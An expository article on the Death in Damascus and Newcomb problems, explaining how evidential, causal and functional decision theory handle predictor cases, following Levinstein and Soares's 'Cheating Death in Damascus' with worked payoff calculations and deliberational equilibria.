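# Cheating Death in Damascus: decision problems with predictors, and whether functional decision theory outperforms its rivals on them

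## What is the Death in Damascus problem, and why test theories of choice on it?

Death in Damascus is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and values should choose. A man must decide which of two cities to be in tomorrow. Death has already predicted his decision and will wait for him in the predicted city. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) brought the problem into philosophy in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. It has become a standard test for theories of rational choice because as soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to think he would survive in the other.

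In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) test the two leading theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), on a series of related problems and argue that both fail. They propose functional decision theory (FDT) instead. Under FDT, an agent chooses the act that would lead to the best outcome if her decision algorithm were to output it.

### The legend and the appointment book

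In the story, a man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised, then recovers and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo. The next day, Death knocks on the door of the room where he is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death answers that he was surprised to see the man there yesterday because he knew he was due to find him in Aleppo today.

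Gibbard and Harper knew the tale from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, where the cities are Baghdad and Samarra, and from John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra*, which opens with Maugham's version. They believed it was much older. According to *Bandersnatches*, on the crime-fiction blog Criminal Brief, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel later traced it to a ninth-century Sufi text and then to the Babylonian Talmud. In the Talmudic version, King Solomon tries to save two of his scribes from the Angel of Death by sending them away, but he sends them to the place where they are to die.

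The legend is about fate, and running seems sensible because the man does not know how Death works. Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by giving him that knowledge. In their version, Death works from an appointment book that states a time and a place. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states the city he will be in at that time. The book is compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this, and knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow, but not which city it gives.

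Nothing he does tonight can change the entry, but he would take his being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that the appointment is there, and likewise for Aleppo. Suppose he inclines toward Aleppo. Then the book probably lists Aleppo, and he would be safe if he stayed in Damascus. So he inclines toward staying, and now the book probably lists Damascus. This kind of problem is unstable, meaning that as someone grows confident that they will take one option, another starts to look better.

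### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the acts open to the agent and the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. An act and a state together determine an outcome. In the Damascus problem, the acts are staying and fleeing, and the states are "the book has Damascus" and "the book has Aleppo". Two of the four outcomes are deaths and two are escapes. The agent has a credence in each state, meaning a degree of confidence that behaves like a probability, and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad she judges it to be. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

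The difficulty is deciding which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, failing is worth 0, and studying lowers the value of either outcome by 2. Studying then yields 8 rather than 10 if he passes and −2 rather than 0 if he fails. This makes it a dominated option, one that yields less than some other option in every state of the world.

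His reasoning is bad because studying changes how likely he is to pass. If his chance of passing is 90 percent if he studies and 30 percent if he doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. Avoiding dominated options is a sound rule only when the states do not depend on the acts, so the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts a table of acts and states as adequate only if the states are independent of the acts.

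But "independent" could mean two things: that an act makes no causal difference to a state, or that it gives no evidence about the state. Studying both helps to bring about a pass and is a sign that one is coming, so the student has no need to distinguish these meanings. The distinction matters for the man in Damascus because his journey has no effect on the book but is excellent evidence of what is in it.

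### Evidential and causal decision theory

EDT takes the evidence at face value. An agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome:

U(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s)

In this formula, *a* is an act, *s* is a state, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome they produce together. The sum is over all states. P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence in the state on the supposition that she in fact performs the act. The calculation therefore includes any correlation between act and state, whatever its cause.

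CDT keeps the shape of the formula and changes the probability:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) u(a, s)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a calculus for reasoning about interventions. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and a drop in a barometer's needle, so someone who sees the needle drop should become more confident of a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand should not. The first person conditions on the needle's position, written P(storm | low), and the second intervenes on it, written P(storm | do(low)).

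To keep track of such differences, the agent uses a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows stand for possible directions of causal influence. Air pressure has one arrow to the needle and another to the storm, and no arrow runs from the needle to the storm. Levinstein and Soares define an intervention in these terms. The agent sets one variable to a chosen value, revises her credences about that variable and everything causally downstream of it, and leaves her other credences as they were. A follower of CDT intervenes in this way on her own act. (If she is unsure which graph is correct, she does the calculation for each candidate and averages the results by her credence in each.)

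An older way of stating CDT uses "if" sentences instead of graphs. The agent distributes her credence over dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies, for every available act, which state would obtain if she performed it. Versions of the theory differ in the facts they assume about what would happen. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome would result from an act, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only a fact about what the chances would be, and Sobel and James Joyce require neither kind of fact. Levinstein and Soares set these disagreements aside because they think their objections hold against any standard version.

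EDT and CDT recommend the same act in most everyday decisions. They agree whenever the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes. Decisions involving an accurate predictor do not meet this condition, because the prediction matches the act without being caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since left, and the contents can no longer change.

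| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be as accurate about one-boxers as about two-boxers. EDT then gives

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. Very little of this depends on the figure of 99 percent. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead for any predictor who is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

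CDT evaluates an agent's options using a causal graph. Her earlier predisposition has arrows to both the prediction and her act. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine what she earns. No path leads from the act to the contents, so intervening on her act doesn't change her credence *q* that the box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing for every value of *q*, whatever she expects herself to do. If she is sure that she will two-box, *q* is 0.01, and she compares $10,000 with $11,000. If she is sure that she will one-box, *q* is 0.99, and she compares $990,000 with $991,000.

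The table gives the same result without any probabilities, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. The student argued the same way, and his argument failed because studying raises his chance of passing. That reply doesn't work here, at least on the causal reading of independence, because leaving box A on the table has no effect on what is in box B.

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, that they divided almost evenly over what it was, and that many of them thought the other half were being silly. The profession has not converged since. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 39.0 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one. The two sides do not disagree about the set-up. A two-boxer grants that people who one-box usually leave with a million dollars, and a one-boxer grants that the money is already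 in the box or already absent. Each relies on a principle that nobody questions in ordinary cases, and Newcomb's problem is constructed so that the two principles conflict. Asking people to consult their intuitions about it once more is unlikely to help. (Whether the one-boxers' riches are themselves an argument is a separate and much-disputed matter.)

### Why Damascus might do better

Levinstein and Soares accept this. They favour one-boxing, but they say that Newcomb's problem "cannot be counted as dispositive" while intuitions about it are so divided. They plan to start with problems where they expect nearly everyone to agree on the answer, find the theory that gets those right, and only then apply it to Newcomb's problem. They add that if the clear cases made FDT the consensus theory, one-boxing should become the consensus answer to Newcomb's problem too.

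Unstable problems suit this plan because, like Newcomb's problem, they involve an early and reliable prediction that the act cannot influence, but they lack the dominance that makes two-boxing attractive. In Death in Damascus, each city is the better choice if the book names the other, so a committed two-boxer cannot simply appeal to a column-by-column comparison. Her theory, CDT, also no longer gives a single recommendation, because which city it ranks higher depends on the man's credence about where he will go. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence about her own choice changed the values of the two acts but never their order.

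The original version is not much of a test. The man almost certainly dies in either city, so EDT rates the two as equally bad, and few people have a firm view about which he should pick. Levinstein and Soares base their argument on altered versions that give clear verdicts. These add a small price for the journey, a way of becoming unpredictable, or a third destination.

One could also object to judging theories by intuitions about such cases. Joyce, whose treatment of unstable problems is the one Levinstein and Soares examine most closely, puts little trust in these intuitions, even when they are strong and widespread. In a 2012 passage quoted in William Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), Joyce cites more than fifty years of psychological research on the predictable errors people make when they evaluate acts, errors that often persist after reflection. He was defending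 CDT over a different problem, but the point applies generally. If he is right, a theory must do more than match most people's intuitions about Death in Damascus. It must also explain why those intuitions are correct. Levinstein and Soares do offer an explanation, that CDT goes wrong because it overlooks a real way in which a prediction depends on the agent, but this claim needs its own defence.

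### The paper and its problems

*Cheating Death in Damascus* has two main versions. The first, Soares and Levinstein (2017), was for the Formal Epistemology Workshop held in Seattle in May 2017. Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, and Levinstein was a decision theorist affiliated with Rutgers University and the University of Illinois. MIRI announced the paper on 18 March 2017 and presented functional decision theory (FDT) as its proposal for a general-purpose decision theory (MIRI, 2017). The second is a revision that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted, as MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported, and printed in May 2020 with Levinstein's name first.

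The 2017 abstract called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal", a word the more cautious journal abstract drops. The 2017 abstract also ended by acknowledging that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals (what would be true if a function returned a value that it does not return) and of similarity between algorithms. The journal abstract omits this, although the body of the journal manuscript acknowledges it more than once.

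The paper discusses eight problems, most adapted from earlier work. Andy Egan devised the psychopath button in 2007, Arif Ahmed devised the coin case in 2014, and the paper uses Joyce's version of the murder lesion. In five of the problems, a predictor has forecast the agent's choice. In the twin case, a psychological duplicate is making the same choice in another room. In the other two, the choice is a sign of something about the agent.

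| Problem | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Two psychological twins in separate rooms each cooperate or defect. Each would most like to defect against a cooperator, and prefers joint cooperation to joint defection. |
| XOR Blackmail | An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the agent's house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites, at a cost of $1,000,000, and she will not. |
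| Death in Damascus | Death, a perfect predictor, is coming tomorrow. The agent values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. |
| Random Coin | Fleeing is free, and for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin to choose her city. Death can foresee the purchase but not how the coin lands. |
| Newcomb's problem | An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. |
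| Death on Olympus | Fleeing to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where dying would bring a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to her. |
| Psychopath Button | A button kills all psychopaths, which the agent would welcome. She is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. |
| Murder Lesion | An agent with a gun aimed at a despot may have a brain lesion, found in 20 percent of people, that makes them readier to shoot and certain to miss. |

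## How does functional decision theory choose?

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers each conclusion her reasoning could reach and works out what else in the world would be different if she reached it. The simplest problem where this matters doesn't involve a predictor.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the agent these payoffs, and the twin's mirror them:

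| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the contents of box B. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) treats them alike. Her choice has no causal effect on her twin's, so she holds fixed her credence *q* that her twin will cooperate. Cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they each get $1,000.

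A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's choice. If she is certain that the two choices will match, she expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so she cooperates.

A follower of FDT also cooperates, but she thinks of the two choices as two runs of one procedure. If the procedure outputs "defect", both twins defect and she gets $1,000, whereas if it outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. She cooperates because that outcome is better for her. She cares only about her own payoff, and with the same payoffs she would defect against a stranger whose choice had nothing to do with her reasoning.

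Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain the relation between the twins, which they call subjunctive dependence. A working calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both depend on the same mathematical function. If both calculators happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would write something different if the display were different.

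A causal decision theorist could reply that a common cause, such as a shared upbringing, makes the twins match, just as a common cause links a barometer to a storm. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that calculators built by two civilisations that had never met would also agree, because both civilisations had discovered arithmetic. This shows that such a match doesn't need a common physical cause, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should treat her twin's choice as varying with her own when she deliberates, which is where CDT and FDT disagree.

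### The formula

Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, turn the twin's reasoning into a rule for calculating expected utility:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) u(a, s)

The act *a*, the state *s*, the utility u(a, s) and the credence function *P* are the same as in the formulas for EDT and CDT. *G* is the agent's graph, which resembles a causal graph but also has arrows for logical influence, such as from a function's value to every system that computes the function. FDT(P,G) is a variable for the act that the FDT procedure returns given *P* and *G*. The procedure also takes the agent's utilities and observations as inputs, but each problem fixes these, so the notation FDT(P,G) omits them. The "do" marks an intervention, as in CDT.

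CDT's formula has do(Act = a) in the same place, and this is the only difference between the two. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as intervening on the agent's algorithm instead of its action.

The formula looks circular because it refers to the output of the procedure the agent is using to choose. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this is harmless because the agent needs a name for the output, and she can have one before she knows its value, much as someone can write *x* before solving an equation for it. They cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

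FDT(P,G) is the right variable only for an agent who already follows FDT. Levinstein and Soares also give a more general formula, in which an agent considers what would happen under different outputs of whatever algorithm she actually runs.

### The graph, and Newcomb's problem

In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, the variable FDT(P,G) replaces the agent's predisposition from CDT's graph. It has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The rest of the graph stays the same, but the FDT and CDT agents intervene at different points.

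When an agent who follows CDT considers one-boxing, she sets her act to "one-box", which cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act. This does not affect the prediction, so her credence *q* that box B is full stays the same.

If she follows FDT, she sets FDT(P,G) to "one-box", which has arrows to both her act and the prediction. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the prediction becomes "one-box" with probability 0.99, because the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred. Box B is therefore full with probability 0.99, and she works out her expected earnings from that. She repeats these steps for two-boxing and compares the results.

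| What the agent supposes | Probability that box B is full | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Act = one-box | q | q × $1,000,000 |
| Act = two-box | q | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT(P,G) = one-box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| FDT(P,G) = two-box | 0.01 | $11,000 |

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. The last two figures are the same as EDT's, although the agent arrives at them differently.

This verdict depends on an assumption about how the predictor works. In the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein inferred from the accuracy of the prediction that the predictor must be running an algorithm much like the agent's. In the journal version, they assume instead that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, and add an example to show that the assumption is needed. Suppose 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye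 colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this will take both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever she decided.

EDT gives the same advice if she knows the colour of her eyes, since she then knows what the predictor expected. But suppose she has never seen a mirror, considers herself typical of the population, and knows that most people with brown eyes take one box. Then EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, because doing so is evidence that her eyes are brown. FDT still recommends taking it. So a high success rate is not enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing. The agent must also believe that the prediction depends on her reasoning, and the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify whether it does.

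The agent leaves the other box behind even though she foresees that she will one-box and is therefore 99 percent sure that box B is full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she evaluates two-boxing by supposing that her procedure outputs "two-box", and under that supposition box B is probably empty. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her concluding that she should take it alone. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

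Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument that two-boxing is better because it pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. That argument varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. On their view, each theory has its own way of constructing hypothetical alternatives, and so its own notion of a dominated option. Dominance therefore cannot decide between the theories.

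"Cheating Death in Damascus" is right that a causal decision theorist cannot use this kind of dominance as independent support for CDT. The calculator comparison is less convincing. A two-boxer can find the box full, because a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time sometimes fills it for a two-boxer. Even with a perfect predictor, a causal decision theorist will say that the money in the box is a physical thing that stays where it is, unlike the answer to a sum.

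### Acts, algorithms and observations

FDT ranks acts, even though the agent supposes different outputs of her algorithm. Levinstein and Soares say that it is a theory of what to do, not of which algorithm to have. The distinction matters because causal decision theorists can agree that being disposed to one-box is profitable. A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the predictor made a forecast, but she denies that this makes one-boxing rational once the prediction has been made. FDT ranks the act of one-boxing above two-boxing even then.

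Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines having other decision rules, finds the one that would have served her best, and does what it prescribes. They hoped to avoid asking what would happen if a function returned a value that it does not return, but the variant raises the same question. The predictor forecasts what the agent's actual rule will do, and that rule is to compare other rules. So to work out how she would fare with another rule, she has to suppose that the predictor expects her actual rule to behave like that one.

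FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent uses her observations. A follower of CDT updates her credences on an observation and then compares her acts, whereas a follower of FDT uses the observation to decide which output of her decision procedure to vary. If she sees a letter on the table, for example, she asks what would happen if her procedure returned each available act on seeing the letter.

In Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000.

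A follower of FDT asks what her decision procedure should output when she sees that box B is full. Let *r* be her credence that she would take both boxes if box B were empty, and let the predictor again be 99 percent accurate.

- If the procedure returns "one-box", there is a 99 percent chance that she sees a full box and gets $1,000,000. There is a 1 percent chance that she sees an empty one, and then she gets $1,000 if she takes both. The total is $990,000 + r × $10.
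- If it returns "two-box", there is a 1 percent chance that she sees a full box anyway and gets $1,001,000. There is a 99 percent chance that she sees an empty one. The total is $10,010 + r × $990.

If she is certain that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. So she leaves $1,000 behind even though she can see that box B is full, because she gives weight to the hypothetical case in which it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people consider two-boxing rational here. They defend FDT's verdict on the grounds that an agent who would take both boxes will almost always find box B empty.

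### What the theory leaves unfinished

The quality of the formula's recommendation depends on how accurate the agent's graph is, and nobody has a general method for drawing that graph. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that no comparable method exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

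Levinstein and Soares have the agent start with a graph that records which variables depend on the output of her algorithm. They would prefer to give her an operator that could take any logical claim and revise her credences as if it were true. She could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, or suppose that her own algorithm returned "two-box". They use the graph because they don't know how to define such an operator.

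Levinstein and Soares also leave for later work a theory of counterpossibles (the logical counterfactuals mentioned in the 2017 abstract) and an account of similarity between algorithms. They think it is clear in all their examples what depends on the agent's algorithm. This is plausible for exact duplicates but less obvious for a predictor known only by her success rate, as the case of the blue-eyed agent shows.

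### Forerunners

In the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a successor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009).

Timeless decision theory already had FDT's central idea, that an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her computation everywhere it runs. In the LessWrong discussion *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, one participant described Yudkowsky's theory as more or less CDT with a different account of dependency hypotheses, a description that also fits FDT.

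Yudkowsky and Soares also take from the 2010 work an argument that one-boxing need not rest on correlation alone. In its example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A follower of CDT would pay nothing for a binding promise to give up smoking, because giving it up wouldn't protect her. But she would eagerly accept a binding promise to one-box if it took effect before the prediction. So even under CDT, the predictor and the lesion differ in a way that matters to choice. FDT keeps this distinction but changes how the agent handles observations. In timeless decision theory, she updates on what she sees before comparing her options, whereas in FDT she changes where she intervenes.

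Dai's theory already avoided updating on observations. Its agent judges each possible output of her program by its consequences across all the situations she might have been in, including those her observations rule out. FDT treats the transparent boxes the same way, and represents this reasoning with a graph that philosophers can compare with CDT's. FDT's formula ranks one act at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks policies, which are plans that assign an act to each possible observation. As far as they can tell, the two versions disagree only in some problems with several agents.

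In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) also evaluates whole plans, but without using algorithms. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of an agent's credences, utilities and options. He observes that a follower of EDT about to face two transparent boxes would bind herself to take only one, if she could do so before looking. If she can't, she takes both and will probably get only $1,000. His cohesive decision theory tells her to act on the comprehensive strategy that is best given her initial credences, so she gains the advantages of binding herself without having to do it.

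FDT offers the same advantages, but it doesn't evaluate plans by what they would cause or what they are evidence of. This difference matters when the prediction predates the agent's birth. Meacham points out that a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes in that case, because no promise she makes can affect the prediction. FDT recommends taking only one box, provided that the prediction depends on her algorithm.

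In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended cooperation by evaluating dispositions. He called a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. His rational agents cooperate with people they recognise as willing to do the same. Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops an improved version as a rival to CDT. FDT resembles these theories in considering what kind of agent does best. But Gauthier and Fisher first evaluate a disposition and then approve the acts it produces, whereas FDT evaluates the act itself by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it.

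Fisher thinks the traditional appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He recommends his own because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. Levinstein and Soares rely on intuitions about unstable problems, so their argument depends on those cases being clearer than the ones Fisher had in mind.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should one-box. In his account, the agent's causal model includes the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce her act, and she recognises that these also lead to the prediction. Levinstein and Soares describe this as a very non-standard version of CDT. Like FDT, it takes into account what produces the act as well as the act's effects. But Spohn counts only causal influence, so his theory has no counterpart to FDT's claim that a prediction can depend on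 an agent's algorithm without any causal connection between them.

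## What does causal decision theory do when Death has predicted you?

Levinstein and Soares put a price on the journey. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values her life at $1,000, and she can stay for nothing or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She knows that Death predicts perfectly, that he made his prediction yesterday, and that he has to go to the city he predicted. If dying counts as zero, her payoffs in dollars are:

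| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee | 999 | −1 |

Neither option dominates the other, so a follower of CDT has to use her credences. Let *p* be her credence that she will stay. Because Death predicts perfectly, *p* is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. Nothing she does can move him, so she uses the same *p* to evaluate both options:

- staying: 1,000 × (1 − p)
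- fleeing: 999 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

If she starts out 90 percent confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. But if she therefore decides to flee and becomes sure that she will, *p* drops to 0, so fleeing is then worth −$1 and staying is worth $1,000.

So she can't both follow CDT and correctly predict with certainty what she will do. If she is certain that she will flee, then either she stays and her prediction is wrong, or she flees and violates CDT by taking the option with the lower expected utility. Some causal decision theorists accept this. According to Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Gibbard and Harper thought that instability was the correct result because neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that neither still looks best once the agent has decided on it. Levinstein and Soares set this response aside on the grounds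 that a theory that gives no verdict here is not a general theory of choice.

### How deliberation reaches an equilibrium

Other causal decision theorists use a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed in the 1980s, in which the agent treats her own calculations as evidence. When she works out that fleeing is worth $899 and staying only $100, she should become more confident that she will flee, because she regards herself as someone who maximises expected utility. She should then also become more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and she calculates again with these new credences.

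Joyce thinks rationality requires the agent to keep deliberating. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, attributes to him a principle called Full Information, under which an agent must learn all freely available relevant facts before deciding. Her expected utilities are such facts, so if she acted on her first calculation, she would be ignoring evidence.

The model leaves open how far she should shift her credences each time. Skyrms requires only that her rule "seek the good", meaning she raises her credence in an option exactly when it looks better than what she currently expects from the problem as a whole. One simple rule makes the shift proportional to the difference in expected utility. Suppose she moves 0.02 of her credence toward the better option for every $100 by which it beats the other.

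| Round | Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | $100 | $899 |
| 1 | 0.740 | $260 | $739 |
| 2 | 0.644 | $356 | $643 |
| 3 | 0.587 | $413 | $586 |
| 4 | 0.552 | $448 | $551 |

Each round removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5005, and by round 20 her credence matches that figure to four decimal places.

If she reacts more strongly, she overshoots. When she moves 0.08 per $100, her credence in staying goes from 0.900 to 0.261, 0.644, 0.414 and 0.552. Each step changes which city she thinks is better, but her credence still converges to 0.5005. When she moves 0.10 per $100, her credence alternates between 0.900 and 0.101 forever.

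Levinstein and Soares say the important requirements are that her updating makes her more confident of taking the attractive option, but not instantly certain of it. The last rule meets both requirements and never settles, so they are not enough to guarantee equilibrium. Armendt notes that a rule that seeks the good and adjusts her credences continuously always reaches equilibrium in this problem. A rule that works in separate steps may oscillate, but it will converge if the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

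The destination is the same for all the rules that converge. In deliberative equilibrium, further reflection on expected utility no longer changes the agent's credences about her own choice. Here that happens only when the two options are worth the same:

1,000(1 − p) = 1,000p − 1

2,000p = 1,001

p = 0.5005

Each option is then worth $499.50. Her credence in staying ends up slightly above one half because fleeing costs a dollar. At exactly one half, staying would be worth $500 and fleeing $499, so her credence in staying would rise until the added risk of meeting Death in Damascus offset the dollar saved.

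### What the equilibrium permits

At equilibrium, the agent knows how confident to be that she will stay, but she still has to act. Joyce says that she may pick either city, because her options are tied.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He considers instability a real problem for CDT and develops "deliberational decision theory" to avoid it. In a passage that Armendt quotes, he writes that "a rational person must always be in a state of deliberational equilibrium". On his view, an ideally rational agent would have the right credences from the start, so the step-by-step account of deliberation only helps us see that an equilibrium exists.

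Accounts differ on what he thinks the agent should do next. Levinstein and Soares report that on his view CDT ultimately determines only what she should believe, and they object that a decision theory ought to guide action. Armendt describes him as recommending a mixed act, an option that assigns a probability to each city. On this account, someone who acts while 50.05 percent confident of staying thereby performs a mix of 50.05 percent staying and 49.95 percent fleeing. The two descriptions may amount to much the same thing, because if she performs the mix simply by acting with the right credences, the theory gives no further guidance on where she should end up.

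Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many unstable problems this proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's instead. Joyce and Armendt also reject the maxim about regret. Whichever city the agent picks, she will find Death there and wish she had picked the other, so if foreseeable regret made a choice irrational, neither journey could be rational on its own.

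Levinstein and Soares give the agent a more literal way of mixing. She can toss a mental coin with any bias she likes and act on the result. The coin is pseudo-random. She can detect no pattern in it beyond how often it lands heads, but Death can foresee every toss, and she knows that he can. If the coin were truly random, Death would no longer be a perfect predictor, and the problem would be a different one.

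She will want a coin whose bias matches her equilibrium credences. If she instead chose one that landed on staying in Damascus 60 percent of the time, she would be 60 percent confident that Death will be there. Staying would then be worth $400 and fleeing $599, so she would want to overrule the coin whenever it landed on staying. (A note in the paper says staying looks better here, which must be a slip.) With a 50.05 percent coin, she has no wish to overrule the result.

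William Harper made a similar suggestion in 1986 for the version in which travel is free. In that version neither city is ratifiable, but an even mix of the two is. Paul Weirich had already ruled this out in 1985 by supposing that Death would know if the man randomised and would interrupt his rounds to find him wherever he was. Armendt, who recounts both proposals, points out that adding an option changes the problem, so doing this may not count as solving the original one.

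The pseudo-random coin doesn't help the agent, because Death is waiting in whichever city the coin selects. She still dies, and because she pays for the journey in 49.95 percent of cases, she also loses about 50 cents on average.

### The verdicts of EDT and FDT

A follower of EDT evaluates each option by supposing that she takes it. If she stays, Death is in Damascus and she gets $0. If she flees, he is in Aleppo and she gets −$1. She therefore stays.

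A follower of FDT also stays. She reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "flee", she and Death will both go to Aleppo, and she will die a dollar poorer. If it outputs "stay", they will both be in Damascus, and she will die with her dollar. She doesn't use the mental coin, because if it sent her to Aleppo, she would pay the dollar and still die.

| Theory | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Verdict |
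|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $0 | −$1 | Stay |
| CDT, at a credence of 0.9 in staying | $100 | $899 | Flee |
| CDT, at equilibrium | $499.50 | $499.50 | Either |
| FDT | $0 | −$1 | Stay |

At equilibrium, a CDT agent values each city at $499.50, though she is certain she will get either $0 or −$1. Nearly all of that value comes from outcomes she is sure will not occur, such as staying in Damascus while Death waits in Aleppo. She counts these outcomes because she uses the same credences about Death's location when evaluating each act.

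This doesn't require Death to predict perfectly. Suppose he is right 99 percent of the time about people who stay, and equally accurate about people who flee. If his predictions depend on the agent's algorithm, EDT and FDT value staying at $10 and fleeing at $9. The causal equilibrium barely changes.

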